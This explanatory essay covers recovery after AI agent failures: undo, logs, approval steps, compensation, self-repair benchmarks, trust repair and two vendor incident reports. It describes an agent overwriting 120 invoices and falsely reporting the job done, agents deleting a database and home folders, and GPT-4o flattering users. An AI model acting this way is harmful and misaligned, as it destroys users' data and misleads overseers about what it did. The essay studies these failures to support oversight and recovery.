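Suppose a bookkeeper has a folder of finished invoices called "Invoices" and an empty one called "Invoices new". She asks an AI agent to put 120 blank templates in the empty folder and then email the three invoices due that day. The agent puts the templates in "Invoices", where they overwrite 120 finished invoices with the same file names. It emails blank templates to three clients and reports that the job is done. She adds ten more invoices to the folder by hand before she opens an old one and finds it blank.

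Her losses depend on what the software around the agent provides:

| What she has | The 120 old invoices | Her ten new invoices | The three emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lost | Safe | Sent |
| A saved copy of the folder | Restored | Lost, if she restores the whole folder | Sent |
| A saved copy and a log of the agent's actions | Restored | Safe | Sent, but she knows whom to contact |
| All of these, and an approval step that shows each email's contents | Restored | Safe | Not sent, if she reads the prompt |

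She can use the log to find the 120 files she needs to restore and leave the rest of the folder alone. The log also shows that the agent wrote to a folder whose name resembled the right one, which is a clue to the cause. The software should write the log rather than the agent, since the agent reported that the job was done.

The approval step has to show the blank invoices. If the prompt had read only "Send three invoices?", she would have said yes, because that was what she wanted. The saved copy also makes it safer to request her approval less often. If the agent changes 500 files and sends five emails in a week, the software can request approval for only the emails, and she is more likely to read five prompts than 505.

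Until someone fixes the fault, the user can let the agent create files but not replace them, and draft emails but not send them. She would still get most of the agent's help. If the agent writes good templates, she would be relying on it too little if she gave it up entirely, and probably too much if she restored its full permissions the next morning.

A few correct jobs are poor evidence that the fault is gone. Suppose an agent picks the wrong folder in one job out of 50. Without a repair, it still has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of getting the next ten jobs right. Its user would need to see 149 correct jobs in a row before the chance of such a run from an unrepaired agent fell below 5%.

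A test that recreates the conditions of the failure can be much shorter. If the unrepaired agent chooses wrongly half the time when two folders have similar names, it has a 3% chance of choosing correctly five times in a row. She can run this test on copies of her folders if she knows from the log which conditions to recreate.

### How well does undo work?

Most coding agents already have some form of undo, but public reports describe many incomplete recoveries. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of recovery mechanisms in real use, at most one for each mechanism in each system. The run fully recovered in 19 of them and partly recovered in 54. The mechanism failed in 45, and the outcome of the other ten was unclear. Four mechanisms account for most of the reports:

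| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries | What happened in some of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run | 27 | 1 | Some sessions resumed without their settings |
| Undoing the agent's changes | 15 | 1 | An undo in Aider, a coding tool, also removed the user's own recent work |
| Human approval | 22 | 7 | A Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for an installation, and the agent then ran a delete command on the user's home folders |
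| Logs | 25 | 7 | None failed outright, because people could use them to find and repair the damage |

These figures are not failure rates, because in 98 of the 128 cases the only evidence from users came from GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something breaks. The reports do show how an undo can work as designed and still leave a loss. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, the undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had given parts of the job.

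Logs did best partly because a person made the repairs. A programmer can read a list of commands and work out what to reverse, but the bookkeeper would need an entry like "replaced 120 files in Invoices at 10:04". She would also need to know that a saved copy exists. Jason Lemkin apparently didn't know this when Replit's agent deleted his database.

An undo function cannot reverse sent emails, payments or other effects outside the system. For these, engineers use compensation, a new action that offsets the first, such as a refund or a corrected invoice. Hapuarachchi found three research systems whose makers had tested compensation on benchmarks, but none of the 38 systems in the practical groups offered it for the effects of an agent's actions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends identifying irreversible actions before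 an updated agent goes into service and controlling them more strictly. It also recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance. Otherwise, a company may not discover a fault in the procedure until it tries to use it after a loss.

Restoring the files may not be enough. If the agent's context still records the templates as delivered, its next steps will start from a false premise. If the software resets the context as well, the agent may repeat the mistake because it has no record of the first attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the context and the files together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt.

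### Can an agent clean up after itself?

Agents are still poor at repairing errors without help. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made during tasks in areas including banking, telecoms and personal apps. Many such errors trigger no warning. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the change succeeded.

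The researchers recreated the situation as it stood right after each error and had different models continue from there. In some runs, they gave the model no help. In others, they told it that an earlier action was wrong, which action it was, or how to repair it. A full recovery meant correcting the error, leaving protected data intact and finishing the task. In customer-service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

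The best of 12 models fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% with repair instructions. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors could not be corrected and found no fix for another 57. GPT-6.1-sol did far better when it had instructions and the error had a known fix, fully recovering from 13 of 18 such errors in the banking and telecoms tasks. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial agents.

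Agents could complete a task without repairing the original error. In the tests with personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment.

Telling a model that it had made an error often did little. In one set of tasks with known fixes, telling the model that there was an error or where it was hardly changed the results, while giving it repair instructions raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs. The model undid some corrections later in the same run.

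The bookkeeper could therefore tell the agent exactly which files to restore and from where, then compare the folder with the saved copy. She should not just write "you used the wrong folder" and accept the agent's assurance that all is well. If the software has a button for restoring selected files, she can restore them herself.

### Does repair restore trust?

People trust a robot more when it tries to put things right than when it does nothing, although they do not want it to try everything. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, asked 162 people to read about household robots that could not carry out a request. In one story, a robot has to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else has told it to keep the counter clear. It puts them on the table instead. Each participant read four versions of one story:

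| What the robot did | Answers that called its action appropriate | Answers that called its explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, without an explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| An imperfect repair, and named the type of problem | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| An imperfect repair, and gave the reason for the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| An imperfect repair, and gave the reasons for the problem and the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

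Trust was significantly higher in all three versions with a repair than in the one without. But the robot that made no repair also gave no explanation, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the repair and how much from the explanation. Explanations evidently mattered, since approval of the *action* was 29 percentage points higher in the last row than in the second, and those two versions differed in what the robot said.

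Approval also depended on what the repair might cause. In another story, a robot that could not walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants found this inappropriate. Some pointed out that the dogs could run away or a stranger could come in. When Lee and colleagues had 24 people interact with a real robot, five of the eight in the safety scenario preferred it to stop and tell them rather than make repairs automatically.

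This seems to conflict with an experiment by Lane and colleagues (2024). Tabatabaei and colleagues report that, in that experiment, robots that corrected their mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did not react. Both results could hold if people dislike being asked for permission when the repair is harmless but want to be asked when it could make matters worse. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an agent should restore the 120 invoices at once and report that it has done so, but ask before writing to the three clients again.

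Silence after a failure can also leave people unsure whether to step in, as some of Tabatabaei and colleagues' participants reported when the robot ignored its mistake. If a person and the system both attempt the same repair, they can do more damage than the original fault did, for example when a bookkeeper starts retyping invoices while the agent is restoring them.

Compensation may also help restore trust. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study that compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence after a robot had repeatedly failed. Compensation was the most effective response, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot again. However, the robot gave its response in a message, so the study is weaker evidence about repair by action than one in which people watch a robot correct its work.

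People need different responses after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), optimistic participants accepted single errors and were largely indifferent to apologies, while pessimistic ones cared more about visible correction than about the robot's expressions. *Would You Trust Me Now?* found that generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies. A company that tests only an apology may therefore satisfy the users who were least likely to leave.

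These studies all involve robots and rely mostly on ratings. Repairing a mistake on the spot also doesn't fix its cause. A robot that picks up a dropped piece may drop the next one, so people who regain trust after a good repair should trust the robot to recover from failures, which is different from trusting it not to fail.

### What pilots learn from practice

Airlines have long had to prepare people for failures that nobody can list in advance. For *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (2016), Rankin, Woltjer and Field interviewed 20 airline pilots and collected 48 cases of surprise. In their sense-making theory, a frame is the pilot's current explanation of events, and it guides where the pilot looks next.

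Pilots had trouble at several points after a surprise. The first signs could be subtle, and pilots were often unsure what the automation was doing. They had little time and other tasks to attend to, and even once they understood the problem, they still had to find the right action. Rankin and colleagues also describe a tendency, known from earlier research, for people to explain away odd signs so that they can keep their existing understanding of the situation.

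The bookkeeper could make the same mistake. She may assume that she forgot to fill in the first blank invoice she finds, and that a second is a coincidence. A log entry about 120 replaced files would immediately give her a better explanation. The interviews cannot show how common such mistakes are, since pilots described cases from memory and the researchers did not try to count them.

In 2018, Landman and colleagues tested whether practice can make pilots better at this. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised 14 short flights in which an engine or the rudder failed. For ten pilots, the practice was predictable. They learned beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each failure several times before moving on. When the other ten met a new problem, they knew only that something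 would go wrong. Their failures came in mixed order, and the timing, wind and affected side of the aircraft varied.

The pilots then faced a new combination of failures at a different airport. The right engine began to lose power while the aircraft was speeding up on the runway, and later the rudder stopped working properly. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group had added power when the aircraft stopped responding as they tried to level the wings. This made things worse because the extra thrust came mostly from one side.

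Both groups practised for about half an hour, so the amount of practice does not explain the difference. Two pilots in the unpredictable group and one in the other had extended experience of light multi-engine aircraft, but one extra experienced pilot cannot account for seven more landings. The pilots were tested on the same day they practised, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

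In a second test, Landman and colleagues gave the pilots an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that slowly drifted away from the true speed. The groups did not differ significantly in how fast they identified the problem or how surprised they felt. Unpredictable practice had taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, which they could apply in a new situation, but it had not made them noticeably better at handling surprises in general.

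That is a problem for anyone who wants to train users of AI. The physics of uneven thrust is the same on every flight, but a language model's failures may follow no rule that a person could learn in half an hour. The next version may also fail differently, and few users would complete the training.

Recovery is a better subject for practice, because restoring a folder works the same way whatever caused the loss. A maker could let new users practice on dummy files with different kinds of damage. The agent might overwrite a folder in one exercise, edit a few lines in many files in another, and send something that can't be recalled in a third. It is unknown whether this would help untrained people, since Landman and colleagues' participants were professionals with thousands of flight hours.

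### Two companies' public responses

Sometimes users can't fix the problem themselves because the fault is in the model or the servers. Companies handled this differently in two cases from 2025.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and gave users an earlier version. In a longer account a few days later, it explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because other tests looked good. It had not announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch and to tell users about updates more openly.

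Anthropic took much longer to find its faults. From August to early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer texts, another could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third interfered with how the model picked its next word. In September, Anthropic published a technical account with dates and causes. The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour. Some users suspected that Anthropic lowered quality when demand was high, which the company denied.

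OpenAI limited the damage better than Anthropic did. It had a working earlier version to return to, and the fault was the same for everyone, so users' complaints quickly pointed to the update. Anthropic's bugs overlapped and affected different users at different times. Its tests missed them, partly, it said, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic's account did more to help users understand their own experience. A programmer whose assistant had been unreliable for two weeks, while a colleague noticed nothing, could learn that both had been right. She could also learn that the servers had caused the trouble, so she had less reason to avoid Claude for the same tasks once Anthropic had fixed it. But neither company's account told individual users which of the answers they received had been affected, so someone who had acted on flattering advice or put a faulty answer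 into a report had to work that out alone.

The first explanation of a failure may also need revising, as Anthropic's did after the intrusions during its cybersecurity tests. A company that publishes a cause early should say how sure it is, and publish any correction as prominently as the original explanation.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported in these accounts whether its response had changed users' trust or reliance. Counting users afterwards would not be enough to find out. People who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its launch had seemed to like it, so some users may have used ChatGPT less after OpenAI rightly withdrew it.
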